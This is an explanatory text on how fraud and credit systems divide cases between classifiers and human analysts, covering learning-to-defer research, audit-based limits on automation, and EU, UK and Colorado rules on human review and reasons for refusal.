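A lender can rank a day's applications together, but payments arrive continuously, and an analyst who reviews one now may be busy when a more important one arrives. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the cost of sending a case to an expert depend on how many cases are already waiting. In the bank example, the surcharge would rise as the queue grows and fall to zero when analysts are idle.

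Queues matter most when the law limits how long a bank can hold a payment. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, lets a bank hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated a team of analysts working to these deadlines. Any transfer that nobody read in time went through. Under one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of alerts expired unread. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when payments arrive reduced this to 2%. An expired alert is a delayed automatic approval, so a bank that counts every alert as a human review may greatly overstate how much its staff check.

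The best rule also depended on the size of the team. With full staffing, fixed thresholds for alerting and blocking did better than a rule that took account of the queue, but this advantage disappeared with half the analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues matched their simulator to the Brazilian central bank's figures for 2025, but it did not reproduce those for February to April 2026, and it applies one policy to every bank in the country. The comparison between the two staffing schedules is therefore probably more reliable than the simulated losses themselves.

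### Choosing which reviewer to ask

So far, we have assumed that every analyst is equally accurate. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate how likely each reviewer is to be right about a particular case. In the basic version, the system decides a case itself if it is more likely to be right than any reviewer, and otherwise sends the case to the reviewer most likely to be right. If the system's estimated chance of being right about an application is 85%, Ana's is 90% and Ben's is 80%, the application goes to Ana. This happens even if she has 300 others waiting, because the basic version has no workload limits.

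These methods usually require every reviewer's decision on every training case. Fraud teams rarely have such records, since one analyst normally handles each alert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of extra judgements a firm must pay for. DeCCaF, developed by Alves and colleagues at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, needs only one analyst's decision per case. It also accounts for unequal error costs and limits on each analyst's workload.

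DeCCaF begins with a classifier that estimates the probability of fraud. A second model uses the details of a case and the identity of an analyst to estimate the probability that the analyst would decide the case correctly. This model covers the whole team, so it can learn from mistakes that analysts share even when each has a short history. Both models give more weight to costlier errors during training. An optimisation program then looks for the way to assign a whole batch of cases that gives the highest total estimated probability of correct decisions, without giving any analyst more cases than she can handle. An analyst may therefore not receive a case that suits her because she is needed more on another.

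Alves and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier separately. Okati and colleagues show that the best model for full automation may not be the best when people decide some of the cases, because the model should then specialise in the cases it keeps. But a specialised model performs worst on the cases meant for people, and it has to decide those cases when too few reviewers are available. For a fraud desk with changing shifts, training the classifier on all cases looks safer.

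The test used one million synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model screened the applications, and only those it flagged as alerts went to the team of nine synthetic analysts and the classifier. When set to flag about 5% of genuine applications, this model caught 52.1% of frauds in the later months. The remaining frauds never reached the team, so no method of assigning alerts could have caught them.

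The results below are error costs per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrong refusal as 0.057.

| How the alerts are decided | Alerts on about 5% of genuine applications | Alerts on about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random split between analysts and classifier | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
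| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF's reported average reduction in error cost was 8.4% across six combinations of alert rate and error cost. The published averages suggest that this is roughly the gain over the earlier learning-to-defer method, and that the gain over a random split was nearer 13%. DeCCaF was clearly better in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, where wrong refusals had the lowest cost, it beat a random split in only 56% of the test variations. The model of reviewer error also did worse than random there at ranking the analysts' chances of being right.

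The researchers testing DeCCaF fixed how much it could automate by giving the classifier and each analyst roughly a tenth of the alerts, so people handled about 90% regardless of the estimates. The test therefore shows how well the method distributes work among analysts, but provides little evidence about how many analysts a bank needs.

An earlier test by a Feedzai team with some of the same members was less encouraging. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of decisions by 50 synthetic analysts on the same kind of applications. Some analysts follow the model's score closely, some rely on only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older customers. The team tried 300 scenarios that varied the number of cases, the analysts' capacity and the share of analysts absent.

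The simplest method refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to random analysts until the analysts reached capacity, and approved the rest. With the full range of analysts, its error cost was between 746 and 768, compared with 918 for the model alone. Two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes had error costs between 765 and 790. Prediction helped when all the analysts on the team were easy to predict. With analysts who mostly agreed with the model, the better of the two methods reduced the error cost from about 815 to between 783 and 810. Alves and colleagues suggest that the history contained too few frauds to learn from. Spreading that history over 50 people instead of nine probably made the shortage worse.

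### What synthetic analysts cannot show

In both datasets, a formula generates the analysts' mistakes. It converts a weighted sum of the application's details and the model's score into a probability of error. Real mistakes may not follow such a stable pattern, in which case a model of reviewer error would have much less to learn.

The formula also determines how good the analysts are. For DeCCaF, the researchers drew each analyst's average error cost from a range centred on the classifier's own, then capped it at 70% of the cost of refusing every alert. Judging by the test results, this cap was below the classifier's cost in four of the six combinations. The analysts' advantage over the classifier in those tests is therefore largely an assumption, but the comparison between ways of assigning cases to them is still informative.

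Synthetic analysts also don't react to the system, whereas a real analyst might slow down or start to assume that every case she receives is fraudulent. Alves and colleagues note that a highly skilled analyst might receive all the hardest cases and so appear to perform worse than her colleagues. They propose giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare them fairly. The FiFAR team accepts that a firm would need its own analysts' decisions to train a working system.

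Evidence from systems in use is harder to find than evidence from simulations. Deng names Microsoft's e-commerce fraud system, which Nanduri and colleagues described in 2020, as the closest production precedent for dividing payments into approval, review and blocking. This three-way split is much simpler than matching each case to a particular analyst.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Every method above learns from past cases whose outcomes the firm knows. In fraud, an outcome may arrive weeks after the payment, through a customer's dispute or a police investigation, and a blocked payment may never have one because of selective labels. Even national figures leave the true amount of fraud unknown. Brazilians disputed 0.030% of Pix payments in 2025, and banks accepted the complaint for 0.0056% of payments. Zeimarani and colleagues had to set the fraud rate in their simulator to the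 accepted rate, which leaves out unreported fraud.

Ranking can make these gaps worse. Analysts read the cases that the model already scores as suspicious, so their findings come from those cases. If criminals invent a type of fraud that the model scores at 0.5%, no analyst will see it until victims complain.

A sample audit avoids this if it picks cases at random, for example one in ten automated decisions, whatever their score. Most of these cases would never rank high enough to be reviewed otherwise. A £500 transfer with a 0.5% chance of fraud costs the bank £2.50 on average to approve and £7.99 to review, so the bank loses £5.49 by auditing it but learns about similar transfers.

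An audit also has to be more accurate than a routine review. Suppose 1% of approved transfers are fraudulent. The analyst in the bank example would flag 5.75% of approved transfers, including 0.8% that are fraudulent and 4.95% that are genuine. If the bank used 5.75% as the fraud rate, its estimate would be nearly six times the true rate. The auditor needs to find out what happened, perhaps by contacting the customer, and that takes longer than a routine review.

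### Auditing automated decisions with the same staff

Under Deng's framework, which he calls freshness-constrained audit capacity, a person handles every case until recent audits of this kind show that an automated decision is safe enough.

The firm sets an error limit for each action. For example, at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of automatically blocked payments may be genuine. It also fixes up to 40 candidate thresholds for each action. For each threshold, it uses the audits whose outcomes have arrived to calculate a statistical upper bound on the error rate, then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the total is within the limit, the system may automate that range of scores. It automates the widest ranges that pass and sends everything else to analysts. If the approval and blocking ranges overlap, it switches off automatic blocking.

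A stricter limit on the error rate requires more audits. If the audits find no errors and the evidence is fresh, the number needed is log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit and δ is the accepted chance of wrongly passing an unsafe range. With δ at 5%, a 2% limit requires 149 clean audits and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Deng's tests require more, because checking many thresholds over many periods creates more chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck.

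He gives a sample decision record for one day of online payments. Completed audits of 6,643 payments scoring up to 0.0373 had found 85 to be fraudulent. The fraud rate was therefore 1.28%, with an upper bound of 1.906%, just inside the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. No threshold for automatic blocking had passed, so analysts decided the other 490. They also audited 308 of the approved payments, which brought their reviews to 798, or 24.4% of the day's payments. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

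Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, training a model on the earliest data and applying the rules to later periods. The main results include no allowance for the age of the evidence.

| Dataset | Audit rate | Fraud limit for approvals | Automated | Read by a person, including audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline (European card payments) | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
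| Elliptic++ (Bitcoin transactions) | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because people audit some of the automated cases. On the Bitcoin data, these audits take more staff time than the cases the system leaves to people, covering about 24% of all transactions compared with 19%.

More auditing reduces the total workload only up to a point. Deng varied the audit rate on the online payments in a separate set of runs, which gave a slightly lower total at 10%. The middle columns below are calculated from his totals, each of which is the number of cases left to analysts plus the audited share of the rest.

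| Audit rate | Cases left to analysts | Audits of automated cases | Total read by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 23% | about 4% | 27.0% |
| 10% | about 15% | about 9% | 23.2% |
| 20% | about 12% | about 18% | 29.5% |
| 30% | about 11% | about 27% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% provides too little evidence, so people have to decide many payments that the system could have approved. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% spares analysts from deciding only about 4% of payments, but requires them to audit another 18%.

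Automatic blocking passed only on the Bitcoin data. On the other two datasets, a person had to judge every payment that the system did not approve. Deng's 5% limit is much stricter than the cost calculation in the bank example, under which the bank refuses a £500 transfer with a 30% chance of fraud. A highly suspicious payment may therefore go to a reviewer if the firm limits the share of honest customers among those it blocks, but be blocked automatically if the firm only minimises its own losses.

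Reviewers' workload can also rise well above its average. On the European card data, people read 46.0% of payments on average, but in at least one in twenty of the simulated periods they had to read all of them. A team able to read half of all payments would have been too small 40.8% of the time. The analysts would then need the ranking again, and audits would be the obvious work to drop because they save nothing that day, but dropping them would leave less evidence for automation later.

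Deng simulated audits by revealing the datasets' own labels for randomly chosen cases after a delay, so the tests involved no human auditors and no auditing mistakes. The delay was three periods, or three days for the online payments but only three hours for the European card payments. Card disputes generally take much longer. With 10% of the card payments audited, the evidence supported automation 25.4% of the time when outcomes were immediate and 2.9% when they took seven hours.

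The framework was also no more efficient than simpler rules. One alternative used the same delayed audits, with a different statistical test and no age allowance, and needed 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less review than Deng's. On the Bitcoin data, errors exceeded the limit in 20.0% of periods under that rule and 19.6% under Deng's, so the extra reviews brought little visible improvement. Deng's guarantee concerns the underlying risk, which can be within the limit even when errors in a particular period exceed it. The quality of the scores mattered far more. With a simpler scoring model, the share of online payments handled automatically fell from 84.4% to 35.6%.

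### Why past audits cannot settle today's risk

Audits only cover past payments, however many a firm completes. Deng proves that past outcomes and current scores cannot by themselves guarantee anything about the payments a system is approving now. Imagine two banks with identical records up to this morning. Every payment the system approves today is genuine at the first bank and a new kind of fraud at the second. Any rule based on the records makes the same decisions at both banks, so no rule can guarantee a low error rate at both. The records cannot rule out the second case, though the proof doesn't show that it is likely.

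The firm therefore has to assume a maximum rate at which risk can rise. Deng's stability assumption is that today's error rate is at most the average in the audited period plus a fixed rate of increase times the average age of the audits. In the sample record, the audits were 15.21 days old on average, and the upper bound was 0.094 percentage points below the limit. Allowing for an increase of 0.01 points a day would add 0.152 points to the bound, so the range would fail, although a narrower range might still pass.

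Even small allowances greatly reduce automation. An allowance of 1% of the limit for each period reduces the automated share of the online payments from 84.4% to 53.0%. At 2.5% the share is 5.4%, and at 10% no decisions can be automated in any of the three datasets.

Deng also simulated the effects of choosing the wrong allowance for change when the true risk was 5% above the limit. A firm that made no allowance wrongly authorised automation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with at most 4.06% for one that chose correctly. Allowing for one and a half times the true change nearly eliminated this error, but reduced the chance of authorising a safe system from 29.5% to 1.2%. The firm can't simply estimate the right allowance from its history. When Deng tried this, the audits were so sparse that the estimated upper bounds on change were between 8 and 16 times the error limit. Someone has to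 choose and defend the figure, and Deng says they should do so before seeing the audit results.

Deng had hoped that one level of allowance would work as a general signal to return all cases to people. Before examining a fourth dataset, the same synthetic account applications that the Feedzai researchers used, he predicted that automation would fall to zero when the allowance reached 10% of the limit per period. Automation stayed at 99.2%, and the prediction failed in all ten runs. The audits were only one month old, which is one period in that dataset, so the allowance used up a tenth of the limit. Deng concludes that a firm must set the allowance according to the age of its own evidence. The 2% limit was also a very weak test on these data, because only 1.3% of the applications were fraudulent and a bank could have approved all of them without exceeding it.

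## When the law requires a person, before or after the decision

A firm chooses the thresholds and rankings described so far, but the law can override them. It may require a lender to have a person judge an application that the lender would otherwise refuse automatically based on the cost calculation. Or it may allow the automatic refusal but require the lender to review the decision if the applicant asks.

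### Three kinds of rule

Some rules require a person to be involved before a decision takes effect. Several US states let only a clinician deny certain health insurance claims, and the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules require human involvement in some decisions to turn a customer away. Other rules let a system decide first and give the customer a right to human review afterwards, as the EU's latest Consumer Credit Directive does for loan applicants. US federal lending law doesn't require a person at either stage, so a lender can refuse an applicant automatically as long as it gives her the reasons and keeps records.

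The broader laws on automated decisions combine these kinds of requirements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. The UK kept it after Brexit and has since amended its version. The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence systems, and SB 26-189 is a Colorado law on automated decisions about people.

| Rule | When a person comes in | What triggers the rule | Status in late 2026 |
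|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; under most exceptions, on request | A significant decision with no real human involvement | In force, with a change under negotiation |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | On request, with stricter limits for health and other sensitive data | The same | In force |
| AI Act Article 14 | While the system is in use, as its overseer | A system the Act classes as high-risk, such as consumer credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
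| Colorado SB 26-189 | On request, where commercially reasonable | An adverse outcome that an automated system materially influenced | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement restricted |
| US federal credit notices | Never | A refusal of credit | In force |

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right works as a ban, so customers do not have to claim it. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract between the firm and the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer has given explicit consent.

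A firm that relies on the contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers. It also says the law may authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud, so a bank may have a firmer legal basis for blocking a payment than for refusing a loan.

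Suppose the lender with thresholds of 4% and 12% operated in the EU. Its underwriters judge the applications between the thresholds, but the decisions on all the others are solely automated. The EU rule on such decisions would cover even the approvals, since a loan agreement has legal effects. The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be necessary for the contract. It would have trouble showing this because it already employs underwriters who could read the same applications.

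### When a score is already a decision

Until 2023, a lender could apparently avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. A woman known as OQ wanted to see and erase data that SCHUFA held about her, but the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to comply. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's score itself fell under Article 22.

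SCHUFA had calculated the score, but a bank employee who relied heavily on it had refused OQ the loan. SCHUFA could argue that it had made no decision, and the bank could argue that its decision was not solely automated. The Court held on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the processing that settled the outcome would escape the safeguards.

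Noguera, in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that companies had thought Article 22 did not apply to them if a human took the final step. Under the judgment, the credit agency's scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The contract exception is hard to apply to an agency because the applicant's loan contract is with the lender. Noguera expects the same reasoning to apply to other sectors that rely heavily on automated scores, including insurance.

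The judgment gives no percentage for "draws strongly", but a lender could check its records to see how often its staff depart from the score. If 1,000 applicants fell below the agency's cut-off and staff approved two of them, the lender would struggle to argue that its staff made the decisions. It would have a much stronger argument if they had approved 200. The judgment concerns scores from an outside agency. A lender that uses its own model produces both the score and the decision, so a dispute is more likely to be about what its underwriters contributed.

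### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the change to Article 22 as a move from a general ban towards easier automated decisions. The Commission's text would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Employing underwriters would therefore no longer make it harder for a lender to use the exception. Customers would keep the right to ask for a person afterwards.

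The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted the Commission's change. Its presidency circulated a first draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that this draft removed the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft offered new wording, which *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticized as practically no different from the present rule.

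The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether that text keeps the Commission's change. Summaries by Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and by SCL, the Society for Computers and Law, list the changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. This is consistent with the Council leaving the article unchanged, as its earlier drafts suggest, but does not prove it.

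The position is not law. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the two must negotiate. According to Lewis Silkin, EU leaders hope to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until any change becomes law, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### The UK's replacement

The UK has already made a larger change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Article 22B limits significant decisions of this kind when they use special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. For the rest, Article 22C requires the firm to tell the customer about the decision, let her make representations, and enable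 her to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

A British lender can therefore usually refuse the woman's £8,000 application automatically without showing that automation was necessary, but it must then give her the four safeguards. An insurer that assesses an injury claim from medical records has less freedom, because those records are special category data. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so British courts can take it into account but are not bound by it.

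The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in 2026 and took comments until 29 May. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) describes what the draft would mean for employers. The ICO wants them to assess thoroughly how much humans are involved, and to be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision when it could just analyse the candidate's data. It also thinks a general privacy notice is unlikely to be enough to tell people about automated decisions. Lenders and insurers fall under the same articles, but some of the ICO's demands, such as monthly checks for bias, come from its work on recruitment and may not apply to them.

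### What counts as meaningful involvement

Both the EU and UK rules depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. In the UK, anyone judging this must consider how far the firm reached the decision by profiling, which includes credit scoring. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that EU data protection authorities look for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. It adds independence, time and information to these criteria.

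Each of these can fail separately. An underwriter may have the authority to reverse a refusal but only 40 seconds to read the file, or plenty of time but no more information than the score. DLA Piper also warns about workflows in which a reviewer has to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. When reviewers are busy, that extra work can turn the system's recommendation into the decision. It also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it.

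The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist on human intervention that covers decision logs, training, the authority to suspend a system, and figures such as how often reviewers override it and how long they take. These figures need careful interpretation, because very few overrides could mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions. A firm could find out which by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

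The legal test governs how a reviewer decides and sets no standard of accuracy. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% each, so by the earlier formula she would remove none of the expected loss. She might still have all the authority and time the test requires, though regulators would presumably question her competence.

### Oversight of the system under the AI Act

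Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it does not require a person to judge each case. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or override its output and interrupt it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender might therefore comply with a small team that monitors the scoring model and can stop it, even if nobody reads most refusals before they are sent.

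The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and those that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and the insurance entry does not cover motor claims. So of the three decisions in the opening example, only the loan clearly falls under Article 14.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, is now 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported during the negotiations that both the Council and the Parliament wanted this later date. The Council adopted the change on 29 June 2026 and it took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so EU lenders must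 still comply with its rule on individual decisions in the meantime.

### Colorado's right to review

Colorado passed a broad law on AI and discrimination in 2024, postponed it twice and then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including lending and insurance. The National Law Review summarises the detailed rules that the state's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026. The rules expressly extend to loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to decisions about repayment plans as well as lending.

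A firm must tell customers that it uses such technology. If the outcome is adverse, the firm must give the customer further information within 30 days, and the customer can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have mistakes corrected. The customer can also request meaningful human review and reconsideration, but only to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Factors in judging this include the potential harm to the customer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available.

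Most of the factors in Colorado's rules are quantities from the cost calculation, but the rules also include the customer's loss, which a firm following its own interests can leave out. A firm that declines a review as commercially unreasonable carries the burden of proof and needs specific evidence. A lender that has never measured what a review costs, or how long its staff take, may find this evidence hard to produce.

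The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects firms from investigation and penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's injunction request. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the state's attorney general agreed that the pause would also cover any replacement law, including SB 26-189.

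The order did not decide whether either law is constitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) attributes the order to the likelihood that a new bill would supersede the first law. Chambers reports that xAI must file its request within 28 days of the formal rulemaking. If that period runs from the adoption of the rules, the deadline would be 17 December 2026. A lender that ignores a request for human review in early January could therefore be breaking a law in force without risking a penalty from the state.

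### How the rules change the routing

The effect of each kind of rule is easiest to see on a small loan. Suppose a lender offers £500 loans, and the costs (£500 for a default, £50 for a wrong refusal and £5 for a review) and reviewer accuracy are the same as in the £500 transfer example. The table gives the range of default risk within which its underwriters would review applications under each duty.

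| Legal duty | Underwriters review |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% to 28.8% |
| A person must judge every refusal | Everything above 1.9% |
| Every refusal brings £10 of extra work | 2.0% to 33.5% |
| Only automated refusals bring £10 of extra work | 1.9% to 35.6% |

A rule that a person must judge every refusal prevents the lender from refusing applications automatically, however high the risk. For an application with a 50% chance of default, a review costs the lender £31.25 more on average than an automatic refusal, and only £5 of that pays for the underwriter's time.

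Duties to give reasons, send notices or keep special records work as an added cost of refusal. Call this cost k. Without a reviewer, the lender should now refuse when

p > (C_FP + k) / (C_FP + C_FN)

If k is £10, the threshold rises from 9.1% to 10.9%, so the lender approves a few more people to avoid the paperwork. With a reviewer, the change mainly affects the top of the band. The band widens most if human refusals are exempt from the duty, because the lender can then avoid some of the cost by sending cases to an underwriter.

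When the law gives people a right to review after the decision, underwriters review only the cases of those who ask. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 1,000 people whose average risk of default is 50%, and 100 of them ask for a review. If those who would repay are as likely to ask as those who would default, the underwriters will reverse about 48 of the 50 wrong refusals they review, but also approve 10 people who will default. The lender loses £3,125 compared with letting the refusals stand. About 450 people who would have repaid remain without a loan because they never asked.

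The people who ask for a review may not be typical, though. If borrowers who would have repaid are two and a half times as likely to ask as those who would have defaulted, the average risk among the requests falls to 28.6%, just inside the range where a review pays for itself. The request would then give the lender useful evidence that it did not have when it refused the loan. The strength of this effect depends on whether applicants know their own prospects. Fraudsters know they are committing fraud, but many people who default on a loan expected to repay it.

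The lender cannot rank these requests against its other work as freely as it ranks cases in the review band. If underwriters can read 250 cases a day and must answer 60 requests, they have room for only 190 new applications. Each remaining review becomes more valuable, so the lender decides more borderline cases automatically, which may produce more requests.

### Why a firm may add a reviewer it does not want

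When the law requires a person to review an application before the lender refuses it, the lender's cheapest option is a reviewer who agrees with the score. For the application with a 50% chance of default, an underwriter who always confirms the refusal costs £30: £25 for the refusal and £5 for her time. One who uses her own judgement costs £56.25. On these figures, the lender would prefer her to follow the score whenever the risk of default is above 32.2%. The lender could encourage this without ordering it, by setting a target for cases per hour or requiring a form for each override.

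The same incentive exists when the law attaches duties only to solely automated decisions, as the GDPR and the UK articles do. An EU lender that adds a person to every refusal no longer has to find an exception in Article 22 or provide its safeguards, if the person's part is meaningful. In the £500 example, a reviewer who merely confirms refusals is worth adding once those duties cost more than £5 a case. The tests of meaningful involvement and strong reliance exist to stop this, so a lender that tries it runs a legal risk, although an outsider will find it hard to prove that a reviewer who clicked "confirm" did not think first.

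Colorado's law applies when automated technology materially influences a decision, so it still covers a refusal signed by an underwriter who relied on a score. The drawback of this broader trigger is that it also covers firms whose staff do use their own judgement.

Duties that apply only after adverse outcomes also affect which decisions a lender automates. When a lender approves a loan, it has no adverse-outcome notice to send and no request for reconsideration to handle. Even under Article 22, which covers approvals too, few people will contest a loan they wanted. It is therefore convenient for lenders to automate approvals and have people handle refusals. This protects applicants from wrong refusals but does little for those who receive a loan they can't repay, because underwriters who spend all their time confirming refusals don't check approvals.

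### For and against mandatory review

The economic argument for requiring human review is that firms don't account for the losses their wrong decisions cause customers. A lender that ignores these losses will refuse some people automatically even though a review would reduce the total loss. Charging lenders for each wrong refusal would not easily correct this, because neither the lender nor the state can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Requiring human review is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't depend on knowing which refusals were wrong.

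Others defend review as a matter of rights. In its response to the Digital Omnibus, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's state governments, attached great importance to keeping human oversight of automated contract decisions and linked it to protection against discrimination. On this view, a person should be able to explain her circumstances to someone who can act on them, even if the reviewer makes as many mistakes as the model.

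On the economic argument, however, a blanket requirement goes too far. For an application with a 95% chance of default, refusing automatically costs £10 on average and a review costs £100.50, even if a wrong refusal also costs the borrower £150. The requirement also takes underwriters away from borderline cases, where their judgement is worth more. The lobbying submission *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* argues that data protection authorities' reading of the present rule already obstructs automated decisions. It warns that even the Commission's version might still require firms to consider whether a human process would work equally well.

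DLA Piper favours strong oversight but raises a different objection. If a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harmful results, the company using it should reconsider the system or its use instead of relying on reviewers indefinitely. A legal duty to add a human reviewer could weaken the pressure to do that, particularly if the company can blame the reviewer whenever something goes wrong.

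Most of this depends on how accurate reviewers are. If the underwriters caught 95% of bad applications instead of 80%, the lender's own band would reach 58.6%, and a requirement to review refusals would change much less of what the lender does. If they caught only half, even a band that counted the borrower's loss would stop at 42.0%. Legislators who require review are making an assumption about reviewers' accuracy, which can be measured only by testing reviewers.

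Review on request avoids some of the waste because only the customer knows how much a refusal will harm them. Someone who will lose a flat without the loan is more likely to ask than someone who wanted a new phone, so the most harmful refusals should be overrepresented among the requests. A later review is of little use to someone whose payment is blocked at a petrol station. Review on request also favours customers who have the time and confidence to pursue it, and who know enough about the reasons for the decision to say what is wrong with them.

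## Giving reasons that a customer can contest

A refused applicant told that her card balances are too high can dispute this with a bank statement, but she has no similar way to dispute a 16% chance of default. To give her reasons, a lender has to trace the score back to the information that produced it. US and EU law both require lenders to explain automated refusals, but their requirements differ.

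### From points to reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards an applicant points on several factors and adds them up. More points mean lower risk, the reverse of the scores used so far. Suppose a US lender automatically refuses anyone with fewer than 200 points, the total that corresponds to a 12% chance of default, and one applicant gets 160. The lender's software links each factor to a reason code, a short label such as "card balances too high", and prints the codes for the factors on which she lost the most points.

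How many points the applicant lost on a factor depends on whom the lender compares her with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the main US rule on credit refusals. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official comments on the rule, allows the lender to compare her points on each factor with either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants. The figures below are invented, with her shortfall in brackets.

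| Factor | Maximum | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70 | 40 | 42 (2) | 60 (20) |
| Card balances as a share of limits | 60 | 15 | 38 (23) | 45 (30) |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 20 | 37 (17) | 39 (19) |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 50 | 45 | 40 (−5) | 41 (−4) |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 30 | 28 (−2) | 33 (3) |
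| Time at address | 30 | 10 | 18 (8) | 20 (10) |
| Total | 300 | 160 | 203 (43) | 238 (78) |

Both methods give her card balances as the first reason. The second is her short credit history if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, and her missed payments if it compares her with everyone. People who barely passed have often missed payments too, so her record looks ordinary next to theirs. A lender that gives two reasons could send her either pair and still comply with the rule.

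She can't learn from either pair what would have changed the decision. She needed 40 more points to avoid automatic refusal. Clearing her card balances would have added 45, taking her to 205. If the missed payments on her file are someone else's, removing them would add at most 30, and the lender would still refuse her at 190.

### Why the reasons can be unstable

Suppose the lender replaces the card-balance factor with two others, the share of her total limit in use and the number of cards close to their limits. People who do badly on one nearly always do badly on the other, so she might still get 160 points. But her 23-point shortfall against those who just passed is now split between the two factors, 12 points and 11, so her credit history, with a 17-point shortfall, becomes the first reason. If the notice lists four reasons, two describe the same debt and the missed payments are left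 out.

Retraining a model can also change the reasons for its decisions, even if nobody redesigns it. When two inputs are nearly interchangeable, the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. Most of the weight may shift from one input to the other between one month's version and the next, which changes the reasons but barely changes the predictions.

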